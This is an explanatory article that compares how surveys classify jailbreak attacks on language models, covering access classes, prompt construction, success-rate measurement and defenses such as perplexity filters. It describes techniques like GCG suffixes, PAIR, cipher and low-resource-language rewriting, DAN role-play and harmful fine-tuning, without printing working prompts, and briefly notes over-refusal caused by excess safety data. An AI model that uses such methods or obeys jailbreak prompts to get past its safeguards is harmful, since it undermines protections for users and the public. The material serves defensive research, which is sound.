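# How surveys classify jailbreak attacks on language models

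## What a jailbreak is and what a survey's classification is for

A jailbreak is an input that someone crafts to make a safety-trained language model produce output it would normally refuse to give. Language models are the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and their developers train them to decline certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. Researchers and ordinary users have found many ways around that training, and many surveys now classify these attacks, but they do so differently. Some group attacks by what the attacker can see of the model, some by how the attacker made the prompt, and others by what the prompt visibly does or by the weakness it exploits.

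### How a model learns to refuse

A developer first trains the model on a large body of text, which inevitably contains harmful material, as Yi, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models*. The developer then trains the model to refuse harmful requests, mostly in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer shows the model example exchanges, some of which pair a harmful request with a refusal, and adjusts its parameters until it is likely to give such replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better answer from each of many pairs. The developer fits a "reward model" to those choices, then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, while limiting how much the language model changes.

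Wong, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations*, write one common form of the training target as

total loss = task loss + λ × safety loss

where the loss is the quantity that training reduces and λ sets how much safety counts against usefulness. Developers can't simply turn λ up. Yi and colleagues describe experiments in which too much safety data made a model refuse harmless requests as well.

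None of this deletes the harmful knowledge, and none of it installs a rule. What the developer gets is a strong tendency to refuse inputs that resemble the training examples, and a jailbreak is an attempt to get past the tendency. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (the abbreviation stands for "systematization of knowledge", a genre of survey in computer security), put this formally. Take a harmful request P that the model M refuses. The attacker applies some transformation T and sends T(P) instead. The jailbreak succeeds if

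Judge(M(T(P)), P) = true

that is, if a judge finds that the answer fulfils the original request. The judge sees P and never T(P), because the transformation may have changed the wording so much that nobody could read the intent off it.

Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), who work with the industry consortium MLCommons, define a jailbreak in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* as a prompt that a user writes to get around a deployed model's safety constraints. The definition depends on intent, so a jailbreak that fails is still a jailbreak. It excludes retraining a model on harmful examples, because that attack isn't a prompt. Yi and colleagues include retraining among their attacks, but Xu and colleagues leave it out.

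Papers also disagree about how jailbreaks relate to prompt injection. Maple and colleagues treat jailbreaks as a special case of injection. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) distinguishes the two by channel. An injected instruction reaches the model through a web page, a file or a tool's output, while a jailbreak comes directly from the user.

### Attack success rate

Researchers report how well a jailbreak works as an attack success rate (ASR):

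ASR = successes / attempts

An attack success rate (ASR) of 40% usually means that the attack obtained harmful answers to 40 of every 100 harmful test requests. The judge of which answers are harmful may be a person, a trained classifier, another language model with grading instructions, or a list of refusal phrases, in which case any answer containing none of the phrases counts as a success.

The choice of judge matters a lot. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) kept the model outputs fixed and changed only the judge. They ran two attacks on Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 with 520 harmful requests, and gave the 2,080 responses to eight judges from published papers. One attack was GCG, which appends a string of tokens found by automated search. The first author labelled the GCG responses by hand and counted successes on 4.2% of requests for Llama 2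 and 5.0% for Llama 3, which is no real difference.

The eight judges gave rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. OpenAI's moderation tool rated Llama 3 the weaker model (7.7% against 3.5%). The classifier from HarmBench, a benchmark of attacks, rated it the stronger one (1.9% against 4.4%), although that gap was not significant after correcting for multiple tests. The two disagreed because the HarmBench classifier missed fake news and fake reviews, while OpenAI's tool flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. The rate also depended on the cutoff applied to a single judge's scores. On a scale of 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 and above gave 4.6%, and counting only the top score gave 1.3%.

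The human labels come from one person and the models are old, so the exact figures matter less than the spread. Large gaps between attacks are more reliable. All eight judges scored the second attack, which edits the model's internals to remove its refusals, 58 to 91 percentage points above GCG. A gap of two or three points between attacks that different papers scored with different judges means very little.

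Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, add a problem that no judge can fix, which is that methods get different numbers of tries. They re-examine a published comparison in which a method called generation exploitation scored 89% and GCG scored 31%. Generation exploitation drew 392 responses per request and kept the best, while GCG drew one. If a model answers a request harmfully once in a hundred times, 392 draws will produce at least one harmful answer with probability 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. They also sent unmodified harmful requests to a Llama 2 model, 50 times each at a high randomness setting, and reached 83% without a jailbreak. The best jailbreak in an earlier large study of that model scored 88%, with a different judge.

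They also show how a judge's errors can create a difference between models. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts. Then on average

ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Suppose two models both actually fail on half the requests, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. If its mistakes are mostly false alarms on one model and mostly misses on the other, the measured failure rates can be 60% and 46%. The test requests may also be tame. In one inspected set of 160, some of the "harmful" requests were for things like tips on using dating apps.

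Two attack success rates (ASRs) are worth comparing only when the same judge scored both, on the same requests and with the same number of tries. It also helps to know that the judge errs about equally often on both.

### The hazard and the attack

Maple and colleagues distinguish hazards from attacks, which people often confuse. A hazard is the kind of harm at stake, such as violent crime or a breach of privacy. An attack is the means of getting the model to contribute to it, such as encoding the request or giving the model a persona. Risk, in their usage, is how likely the harm is, combined with how bad it would be. Hazards and attacks vary independently. The same encoding trick can be used for a request about weapons or one about fraud, and either request can be made with several tricks.

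Some classifications sort by harm. Yi and colleagues describe one, by Geiping and colleagues, that sorts by the model's detrimental behaviors. *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) assigns harmful prompts to classes of cyber-attack such as phishing and privilege escalation, arguing that earlier schemes capture surface form and miss the attacker's purpose. Sorting by harm is useful to someone who wants to know what a successful jailbreak would be used for. It is much less useful to someone repairing the model, because it doesn't show whether an encoding, a persona or a long conversation made the attack work. A survey of jailbreaks has to identify the technique, so the schemes that matter for it sort attacks and leave hazards to a separate list.

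### Where a defense can act

Yi and colleagues divide defenses into prompt-level ones, which leave the model alone, and model-level ones, which mostly rely on the model's own robustness. Wong and colleagues go by stage of the pipeline, with classes for the prompt, the model, the logits (the raw scores from which the model picks its next token), specialised agents, and training. Put together, and with two additions, they give seven places where a defender can intervene:

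- Safety training, meaning SFT and RLHF as above. Wong and colleagues add the filtering of training data.
- Input checks, which Yi and colleagues call prompt detection. A filter reads the prompt before the model does. One cheap signal is perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text looks to a language model: the gibberish that GCG appends scores high. Such filters also stop a fair number of innocent prompts.
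- Changes to the prompt. The defender rewords it, or scrambles a few characters in several copies and checks whether the answers agree, or adds safety instructions to the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions, which the model reads before the user's message).
- Decoding, the step at which the model chooses each token. The defender can blend in the scores of a safer model, or push the model's internal activations towards refusal.
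- Output checks. A second model screens the finished answer (Yi and colleagues' "proxy defense"), or the model reviews its own draft ("refinement"). Wong and colleagues have no class for this stage.
- Account monitoring. The provider looks at what a customer sends over days or weeks and suspends accounts that keep probing.
- Withholding access. The provider keeps the weights private, hides token probabilities, or limits a model to vetted customers.

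Yi, Wong, and the five-stage list of Xu and colleagues have no class for the last two. This omission matters because Xu and colleagues' own first type of attack uses signals that the provider exposes, such as token probabilities, and the most direct defense against such an attack is to stop exposing them.

### What a scheme consists of

A scheme is a set of classes and the principle that divides them. Anyone choosing between schemes should look first at the unit each one classifies. Maple and colleagues classify single prompts, while Xu and colleagues classify published methods, each of which may generate thousands of prompts. The difference matters in practice. *JailMeter* (2026), for example, found some methods in the literature unsuitable for its test set of 660 jailbreak prompts because they alter the model's sampling settings or force particular tokens into its output.

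A scheme's dividing principle is the property used to separate its classes, and many schemes change it partway through. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2026), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, group jailbreak techniques into seven families by the mechanism that gets past the safeguards. *SoK: PIAtlas* (2026), a survey of prompt injection that maps older schemes onto its own, shows that most of the 31 subcategories within those families instead describe how the attacker constructs the prompt, and a few describe how the conversation unfolds over several turns. Maple and colleagues rule out such changes and require one splitting rule at each branching point.

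Classes are exclusive if no item fits more than one of them. Yi and colleagues have one class for attacks that put a request inside a template and another for attacks that rewrite it. ReNeLLM fits both, because it rewrites the request and then puts the result inside a task such as code completion. They classify it as a template attack, but classifying it as a rewriting attack would be as easy to defend.

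A set of classes is exhaustive if every item being classified fits in at least one of them. Maple and colleagues deliberately give up exhaustiveness by excluding attacks that run over several turns, attacks in other languages, and prompts in which no single technique dominates. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) instead adds a class of "mixed attacks". This class covers combinations, but the attacks in it needn't have anything else in common.

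### Listing and predicting

People use these schemes for two jobs, and a scheme can be good at one and useless at the other.

Listing means finding attacks, citing them and checking that a test set covers them. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* offers a scheme for this, with 316 lowest-level classes for jailbreaking alone, drawn from 2,869 mentions in 712 papers. It keeps ways of discovering attacks on a separate branch. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) uses the much smaller scheme of Maple and colleagues (four families, eight categories, seventeen lowest-level classes) to set its scope, check its coverage and report results by mechanism. A list works if two people put the same attack in the same class and nothing important is missing.

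A classification can also be used to predict which defenses will work on an attack that nobody has tried yet. This requires more than listing attacks does, because the members of a class must respond alike to a given defense. Yi and colleagues' class of gradient-based attacks, which use the model's internals to search for a string to append, contains both GCG and AutoDAN. A perplexity filter catches the gibberish that GCG produces but misses AutoDAN, which searches for readable text. The class is sound as a list entry, but a defender who knows only that a new attack belongs to it can't tell whether the filter will help.

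Maple and colleagues expect grouping attacks by mechanism to line up with how defenses are designed. They may be right, but they publish no robustness results with the scheme because they don't yet trust their judges to be equally reliable on every kind of attack. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) makes the case for prediction more explicitly. The researchers want a detector that generalizes to unseen attacks, and they adopt the division by failure mode from Wei and colleagues' *Jailbroken* (2023), in which either the model's goals conflict or its safety training did not cover the kind of input.

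### The main schemes, 2023 to 2026

The table gives only the top level of each classification. The entry on Shayegani and colleagues comes from Yi and colleagues, and the one on Wang and colleagues comes from *JailMeter*. The table also includes two surveys not yet mentioned, *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (Mao, Cui and colleagues, 2025), which uses two divisions side by side, and *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026). The date for Giarrusso and colleagues is that of the first version, from October 2025. The conference version followed in July 2026.

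| Date | Scheme | Dividing principle | Top-level classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Wei and colleagues | Failure mode of safety training | 2 |
| 2023 | Shayegani and colleagues | Kind of input (text alone, several media, other) | 3 |
| 2024 | Yi and colleagues | Attacker's access to the model | 2 |
| April 2025 | *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* | Training domain that the attack exploits | 4, one of them for mixtures |
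| 2025 | Wang and colleagues | How the attacker produces or delivers the prompt | 5 |
| 2025 | Mao and colleagues | Where the attack acts; what the attacker can see | 2 parallel divisions |
| October 2025 | Giarrusso and colleagues | Main mechanism that bypasses the safeguards | 7 |
| January 2026 | *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* | Attack technique | 6 |
| February 2026 | Maple and colleagues | How a single prompt manipulates the model in use | 4 |
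| May 2026 | Xu and colleagues | Dominant mechanism of the attack method | 7 |

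## Sorting by attacker access: white-box, grey-box and black-box

Many surveys first divide jailbreaks by how much access the attacker has to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds to input. The attacker can use them to compute gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would change the output. A black-box attacker can only send text and read the answer. A grey-box attacker gets some extra signal or control, such as the probability of each token in the answer, but not the weights.

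### Two classes and six subclasses

Yi and colleagues use two classes, white-box and black-box, and split each into three.

Among white-box attacks, gradient-based ones use the model's gradients to build the prompt. GCG, the standard example, adds a suffix to the prompt. At each step it uses the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens for the suffix, tries some of them and keeps the best. Logits-based attacks use the model's raw scores for the next token. Some adjust the prompt until a compliant answer becomes likely, while others leave the prompt unchanged and change how the output tokens are chosen. Fine-tuning attacks retrain the model on harmful examples. Yi and colleagues cite an experiment in which retraining on 100 such examples for an hour on one graphics processor made safety-trained models far easier to jailbreak.

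Among black-box attacks, template attacks place the request inside a story, a series of example exchanges or a piece of code. Rewriting attacks put it into a cipher or a language that is rare in safety training, or use a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters prompts and keeps those that work best. In generation attacks, another language model writes the prompts. In PAIR, for instance, the attacking model revises its prompt based on the target's reply. These attacks can be effective despite the limited access. In one study that Yi and colleagues cite, translating English requests into languages with little training data raised their success rate against GPT-4's safeguards from under 1% to 79%.

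Yi and colleagues divide white-box attacks by what the attacker takes from the model or does to it, but they divide black-box attacks by how the attacker produces the prompt, since black-box attackers all have the same access. Sorting by access alone therefore leaves most attacks in one group. Xu and colleagues record the access that each of 34 published methods needs. Of these, 25 only need to send text and read the output, six need the weights, and three combine text access with a surrogate, which is a model the attacker controls and uses to develop prompts for the real target.

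### Where grey-box access belongs

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models*, also use two classes, with nearly the same subclasses. Their white-box attacker has "partial or full visibility" into the model, which includes someone who sees only probabilities, so they don't need a grey-box class. They order the white-box subclasses by increasing access, from gradients through logits to retraining, but by their own account logits-based attacks need less access than gradient-based ones. They also note that logits-based attacks may weaken when a service returns no probabilities, a limitation that a separate grey-box class would show.

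Dong, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguarding Large Language Models*, define grey-box access as partial access, typically to some of the training data. Their grey-box class contains fine-tuning, planting malicious text in a database that the model consults, and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training. None of the attacks they list in this class depends on reading token probabilities. Their definition of black-box access needs correcting because, taken literally, it bars the attacker from seeing the model's outputs, yet their black-box list includes PAIR, which works from those outputs.

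The surveys disagree most clearly about fine-tuning. Yi et al. and Dong et al. both cite an experiment in which fine-tuning on 340 examples was enough to get harmful answers 95% of the time. Yi et al. count it as white-box, presumably because retraining changes the weights. Dong et al. count it as grey-box and mention that the model was GPT-4, whose weights OpenAI has never released. The experimenters could retrain it only through an interface OpenAI provided.

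Grey-box access makes most sense as whatever a provider chooses to expose beyond the text of the answer. Token probabilities let an attacker see more of the model, and a fine-tuning interface lets an attacker change it. These have little in common technically, but the provider can stop offering either one, whereas a developer who has released a model's weights can't take them back.

In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) use "grey-box" differently again, for an attacker who might know the model's architecture but not its exact parameters or training data. They note that authors don't always treat grey-box as a separate class, and they leave it out of their own list of jailbreaks.

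The table compares how four surveys place the same attacks. A dash means the attack isn't in the survey's list of jailbreaks. Two methods are called AutoDAN. The table includes the one by Liu and colleagues, which uses a genetic algorithm. The other uses gradients to build a readable suffix.

| Attack | Yi and colleagues | Dong and colleagues | Mansour Bahar and Wazan | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
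| GCG | White-box | White-box | White-box | White-box |
| AutoDAN (genetic algorithm) | Black-box | White-box | – | White-box |
| Random search on token probabilities | White-box | – | Black-box | Black-box with surrogate |
| PAL (open surrogate plus queries to the target) | White-box | – | Black-box | Black-box with surrogate |
| ReNeLLM | Black-box | Black-box | White-box | Black-box |
| Fine-tuning | White-box | Grey-box | – | – |
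| Poisoned retrieval | Black-box | Grey-box | – | – |

Surveys disagree most about where to place the random search attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues. It changes tokens at random and keeps a change that makes a compliant opening more probable, so it uses probabilities but not gradients. Yi and colleagues nevertheless classify it as gradient-based. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) calls it grey-box. Xu and colleagues list it as black-box with a surrogate, then describe it as white-box when they discuss its cost.

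Some other disagreements are easier to resolve. ReNeLLM rewrites a request and sends it as text, without needing access to the model's internals, so the white-box label looks like a mistake. AutoDAN scores candidate prompts by how likely the model is to give a particular response. An attacker who sees only the model's text output can't compute that, which counts against Yi and colleagues' black-box label.

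### What access predicts about defenses

Sorting by access helps a provider decide what to expose. A provider can withhold the weights, token probabilities, fine-tuning and control over the sampling settings. It can also block prefilling, in which users write the first words of the model's answer. Xu and colleagues exclude prefilling from the attacks they consider. If the provider knows which attacks depend on each kind of access, it can estimate the benefit of withholding it.

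Releasing a model's weights gives attackers all of this access. It also lets them skip any defense that runs outside the model, such as input and output filters, protective system prompts and account monitoring, because they can run the model on their own machines instead of the provider's servers. Safety training is part of the weights, but attackers can undo it with inexpensive retraining. One group that Yi and colleagues cite did this to Llama 2 and Mixtral and brought the refusal rate for jailbreak prompts below 1%.

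Some evidence suggests that layers outside the model affect attack success. *TeleAI-Safety* (2025), a benchmark with 19 attacks, found that open-weight models typically had higher attack success rates than closed ones. It examined samples and traced the gap to moderation filters on the closed services, which blocked some attacks.

Filters can't fully explain why closed models are harder to attack than open ones, though. Wu and colleagues tested GPT models through an interface that they say adds no moderation. Harmful requests with no jailbreak succeeded only 9.7% of the time on GPT-4 Turbo, against 34% to 42% on five smaller DeepSeek models. The researchers attribute much of the difference between the two families to safety training. A gap between open and closed models is therefore weak evidence about the effect of access itself.

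### Transfer

A prompt transfers when it works on a model other than the one it was developed on. GCG needs gradients, so surveys class it as white-box, but an attacker can run it on open models and send the resulting suffix to a closed service. Yi and colleagues report that GCG suffixes worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, and Dong and colleagues note that most white-box attacks can reach closed models through a surrogate. Wu and colleagues class the original GCG as white-box, but they class GCG-T, which optimizes a suffix on several open models and then transfers it, as black-box.

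How well a prompt transfers depends heavily on the target model. In Wu and colleagues' tests, GCG-T succeeded on 22.3% of requests to GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 9.7% for plain requests, but on an earlier GPT-4 it barely helped (22.5% compared with 20.9%). In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), GCG scored 100% on Vicuna, an old open model, but 15% on GPT-4o and 2% on Claude Sonnet 4.

Having the target's own gradients didn't always help either. On the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the largest that Wu and colleagues tested, GCG reached 55.3% against 40.0% for plain requests. On the 14-billion-parameter version, it did worse than plain requests (35.9% against 41.6%). In their white-box results, the column for an attack called TAP exactly repeats the GCG-T figures. That suggests a copying error, so the smaller differences in their tables deserve some caution.

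Xu and colleagues measured transfer across more attacks. They developed prompts on four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3, and sent them to three open models. The random search attack had the highest average success rate, 43%. PAP, which rewrites requests as persuasive appeals, reached 36%, and CipherChat, which encodes them in a cipher, reached 4%. PAP and CipherChat both need only black-box access, so an attack's access class is a poor predictor of whether it will transfer.

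They also divided each attack's success on the new model by its success on the original one. For PAIR the ratio averaged 1.34, so its prompts did better on models they weren't written for. Xu and colleagues suggest that a prompt written against a well-defended model may fail on that model but still work on a weaker one. All three receiving models were open, so these figures don't measure how often a prompt written against an open model works on a closed service.

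Working on an open model also hides the search from the provider. Against Llama 3, the random search attack used about 444,000 tokens on average, while CodeAttacker, which puts the request into a fixed code template, used about 900. A provider that monitors accounts has a good chance of noticing a random search run on its own service, but if the attacker runs the search on a local surrogate model, the provider sees only the finished prompt.

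The label "white-box" therefore describes how someone developed an attack and doesn't limit who can use it. A company would be wrong to ignore white-box attacks just because nobody outside has its weights. Surveys could help prevent this mistake by recording separately what an attacker needs to develop a prompt and what they need to send it. Xu and colleagues partly do this with their label for surrogates.

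### What a filter sees

Attacks that need the same access can get very different scores from a filter, as GCG and the gradient-based AutoDAN do from a perplexity filter. Dong and colleagues rate how hard each attack is for a person to notice, and their ratings split the white-box class in the same way, with GCG low and both versions of AutoDAN high.

The black-box class is just as mixed. Xu and colleagues tested Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for harmful text, on two black-box attacks. When the attacks targeted a Mistral model, Llama Guard stopped 98% of GPTFuzzer's jailbreaks and 25% of PAIR's. When they targeted a Llama 3 model, it stopped 96% and 0%. The difference may arise because GPTFuzzer mutates templates that people wrote in advance, whereas PAIR composes new text for each request. A defender who knew only that both attacks were black-box could not predict this difference.

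### Success rates by access class

*Jailbreaking LLMs* (Hakim, Gharami and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work from 2022 to 2025, reports that advanced automated attacks routinely achieve success rates of 90–99% on open-weight models and that black-box attacks reach 80–94% on proprietary ones. The difference can't be confidently attributed to limited access, because the ranges overlap between 90% and 94% and pool studies that used different models and judges. The survey also puts the agreement of automated judges at 70% to 93%, depending on implementation, which is a wider spread than the difference between the two ranges.

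The ranges also describe strong attacks, and typical results are much lower. Xu and colleagues tested 13 attacks on ten models with requests from a single benchmark. The average success rate ran from 17% on OpenAI's o1-mini to 62% on open models such as Qwen3-235B. The random search attack scored 99% on DeepSeek-V3 and 0% on o1-mini. All ten models are more than a year old, so neither set of figures is a good estimate for current models.

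### A worked example: withholding token probabilities

Suppose the provider of a closed model stops returning token probabilities and changes nothing else. The table covers Yi and colleagues' six subclasses.

| Subclass | Effect of the change |
|---|---|
| Gradient-based | Mixed. GCG still works as before, because the attacker runs it on an open model. The random search attack loses the signal it depends on. |
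| Logits-based | Large. Attacks that read this model's probabilities stop working on it directly. Attacks that only change the sampling settings continue if the provider leaves those open. |
| Fine-tuning | None. The attacker needs the fine-tuning interface. |
| Template completion | None. |
| Prompt rewriting | Small. Ciphers and translation work as before, but the genetic version of AutoDAN can't score its candidates on this model. |
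| Generation by another model | None. PAIR, for example, uses only the text of the answers. |

Withholding token probabilities affects attacks in three subclasses, some white-box and some black-box. A provider who relied on those two labels would expect it to stop white-box attacks, but it does not affect GCG or fine-tuning. A grey-box class for attacks that need token probabilities would identify the affected attacks directly.

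Those attacks would still be of some use, since an attacker can run them on an open model and send the resulting prompts to the closed one, though success would depend on how well the prompts transfer. If the provider had already released the weights, withholding probabilities would achieve nothing, because anyone who runs the model can compute them.

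## Sorting by how the prompt is made: by hand or by program, token by token or as a whole

Most attacks need only black-box access, so surveys usually divide them further by how the attacker makes the prompt. One distinction is whether a person or a program composes the prompt. A separate one is whether the attack alters individual tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads) or rewrites the request as a whole.

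Surveys often combine these distinctions, and sometimes also combine them with the attacker's level of access to the model. In *Behind the Tip of Efficiency*, a study of small language models, Yi, Cong and colleagues (2025) write that white-box methods tend to produce irregular prompts that are easy to detect, while black-box methods construct readable ones. Yet their examples of black-box methods include encrypting the request, which makes it unreadable to most people.

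*JailMeter* borrows five types from Wang and colleagues: manual, optimization-based, generation-based, implicit and multi-turn jailbreaks. These types have a similar problem because "manual" describes how the attacker makes the prompt, "implicit" describes the text, and "multi-turn" describes the conversation. An implicit prompt written by hand therefore fits two of the five types.

### One distinction that became two

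*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) sorted jailbreaks into prompt-level and token-level. Prompt-level jailbreaks were meaningful text that worked like social engineering, the manipulation con artists use on people. Writing them took creativity and a lot of human time. Programs produced token-level jailbreaks by optimizing the input tokens, which took hundreds of thousands of queries and often gave text that people couldn't understand.

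Each class thus combined a way of making prompts with a kind of text. The same paper's method, PAIR, fits neither combination because it produces readable text that no person wrote. After each failed attempt, the attacking language model sees the target's reply and a judge's score, then tries again.

On the open model Vicuna, PAIR succeeded on 88% of 100 test requests and needed 10 queries per success on average. GCG succeeded on 56% and used about 256,000 queries per request. Ten popular hand-written templates from a jailbreak website averaged 56%, although Chao and colleagues had picked the ten that worked best. Against Llama 2, PAIR scored 4%, GCG 2% and the templates 0%, so a search that needs few queries didn't help much against a model that refused well.

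Definitions have since caught up. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the two levels but notes that either people or language models may produce prompt-level attacks. That leaves four combinations:

| | Alters individual tokens | Rewrites the request as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| **By hand** | Empty, for the reason below | DAN ("Do Anything Now"), which asks the model to play a character without rules |
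| **By program** | GCG | PAIR |

The cell for handmade, token-level attacks is empty because searching token by token takes too much work to do by hand. In the Vicuna test, GCG ran for 500 steps and tried 512 candidates at each. People do misspell words on purpose or convert requests into Base64 (a standard way of writing data as letters and digits), but they are applying known tricks rather than searching for tokens that work.

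People use "token-level" to mean either that an attack searches token by token or that its text is unreadable. If the left-hand column used the second meaning, Base64 would fill the empty cell. The two meanings also classify some attacks differently. The gradient-based AutoDAN searches token by token, as GCG does, but produces readable text, so it belongs in GCG's cell by method and in PAIR's by appearance.

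*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), a system that turns published jailbreaks into runnable code for testing, avoids the problem by giving each attack two labels. "Search" describes how the attack finds its prompts: in a single pass, by repeated sampling, in a loop that uses the target's replies, or by "stateful" selection. "Carrier" describes the form of the prompt, such as a contextual story, formal code or obfuscated text. The two labels vary largely independently across its 30 attacks. The 16 single-pass attacks use four carriers, and the 11 attacks with a contextual carrier include all four kinds of search.

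Which division a benchmark uses affects which attacks it leaves out. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* covers only prompt-level, single-turn, black-box attacks, a rule that excludes GCG but not prompts written by PAIR. *BELLS-O* (2026), which tests guardrails, excludes prompts from both kinds of program on the grounds that they are tied to the model the search ran against. That reason is weak for PAIR. When Chao and colleagues tested PAIR prompts that had worked on GPT-4 against other models, 71% worked on Vicuna and 44% on Gemini, though almost none worked on Llama 2 or Claude.

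### Automated attacks as searches

Methods classed as "automated" have little in common except that no human writes the prompt. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 129 papers on red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), describes them more usefully. It treats each automated attack as a "searcher", comparable to a program that explores a network to find a particular node. Three things define a searcher.

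- The state space is what the program searches over. Some attacks look for a whole prompt. Others look for a suffix that will work when added to many different requests.
- The search goal is what the program aims at. A direct goal is a harmful answer, as scored by a classifier or another language model. A proxy goal is something easier to aim for that tends to lead there, such as an answer that opens by agreeing.
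- The search operation is how the program gets from one candidate to the next. It may use gradients, reinforcement learning, a genetic algorithm, recombined templates or a language model that rewrites the last attempt.

A large classifier scores answers more accurately but slows the search, and the search may find prompts that score well because of the classifier's biases but aren't real jailbreaks. Proxy goals make the search faster, but some of them, such as making the request more convoluted, predict success much better on some models than on others.

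| Attack | Searches over | Aims at | Moves by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Suffixes | An answer that opens by agreeing | Gradient-guided token swaps |
| AutoDAN (gradient-based) | Suffixes | An answer that opens by agreeing, plus low perplexity of the suffix | Gradient-guided token swaps |
| PAIR | Whole prompts | An answer that a judge model scores as harmful | Rewriting by a language model |
| EEE (Casper and colleagues) | Whole prompts | An answer that a classifier labels harmful, plus variety among prompts | Reinforcement learning |

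GCG and the gradient-based AutoDAN search the same space in the same way, but AutoDAN's goal has an extra term that rewards the suffix for being predictable text. That term determines whether a perplexity filter detects the attack. The framework has no component for readability, so a defender can infer an attack's readability from its classification only if the goal includes it.

The framework also shows how much human work goes into automated attacks. Of the 20 methods that Lin and colleagues list, eight start from templates, which are jailbreak prompts already in circulation. PAIR doesn't, but Chao and colleagues wrote the instructions for its attacking model around three persuasive approaches and included examples. An attack can automate its search but start from handwritten material, so a classification should record both.

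Lin and colleagues' separate list of attack strategies is less reliable on this point. It places PAIR's prompt optimization under manipulation of the model's activations, although PAIR does not manipulate activations.

### What automation tells a defender

Whether a person or a program made a prompt helps predict how many queries the attack takes. Someone who copies a template sends one message per request. PAIR, in the setting Chao and colleagues used, sends at most 90, in 30 parallel attempts of up to three rounds each. GCG needs about 256,000 evaluations of the model.

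Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, propose measuring an attacker's strength by the number of evaluations, because text has no natural equivalent of the limit used in image research, where an altered picture must still look normal to a person. They consider a defense worth having if it greatly raises this number, even if a determined attacker could eventually beat it.

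Monitoring accounts for query volume helps only when the attack's search runs on the provider's service, as PAIR's normally does. The provider then receives a burst of related prompts, many of which fail. Hand-written templates leave no search to detect, so a provider would probably do better to look for the same text arriving from many accounts.

Automation also affects how fast new variants appear. PAIR found a working prompt for Vicuna in 34 seconds on average, for less than three cents. GCG is slower; Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, needed 50 hours on one high-end graphics processor to make 1,407 GCG prompts, or roughly one every two minutes. A list of known jailbreak prompts can help against a template that thousands of people copy, but it won't help much against a program that writes a new prompt for each request.

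Google's security researchers found the same difference in speed when they tested Gemini against prompt injection. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), people found the first successful attacks by hand, but manual testing couldn't keep up with the pace of model development or the randomness in the model's behavior. The researchers automated four attacks. Three typically produced a handful of working injections per run. The fourth, which gave a language model examples of earlier successes to adapt, could produce many thousands in the same number of steps.

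Lin and colleagues say that manual attacks tend to be more varied, while automated ones cover the possible attacks more systematically but may miss creative approaches. Whether this holds depends on the program. EEE rewards variety directly, and the Gemini researchers chose their fourth attack partly for its range of writing styles.

Automated attacks can produce either readable or unreadable prompts. One of the four Gemini attacks adds random tokens and keeps those that raise the chance of success, which gives text that people can't interpret. Another has a language model propose and refine attacks in ordinary language. Black-box attacks can be unreadable too. SESAME, a genetic algorithm that only needs to query its target, produces bizarre strings of characters.

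### The perplexity filter

The split between token-level and prompt-level attacks does predict the effect of one defense, the perplexity filter, or did when Chao and colleagues drew it. For a text of n tokens, perplexity is

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(token))

where p(token) is the probability the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. The formula averages the logarithms of the probabilities, reverses the sign and undoes the logarithm. The result is roughly the number of equally likely options the model was choosing between at each step. A perplexity of 6 means that the text was about as predictable as a series of rolls of a die.

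Here are three strings of five tokens each, with invented probabilities:

| Text | Probability of each token | Product | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain English request | 0.05, 0.1, 0.4, 0.2, 0.25 | 10⁻⁴ | 6.3 |
| A string of unrelated fragments | 0.001, 0.0001, 0.0002, 0.0005, 0.0001 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 3,981 |
| An innocent sentence in a language the model has rarely seen | 0.001, 0.0005, 0.0002, 0.001, 0.0001 | 10⁻¹⁷ | 2,512 |

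For the plain request, the logarithms add up to −9.21. Dividing by 5 and reversing the sign gives 1.84, and exp(1.84) is 6.3. A filter with a threshold of 1,000 passes the request but blocks both the fragments and the innocent sentence.

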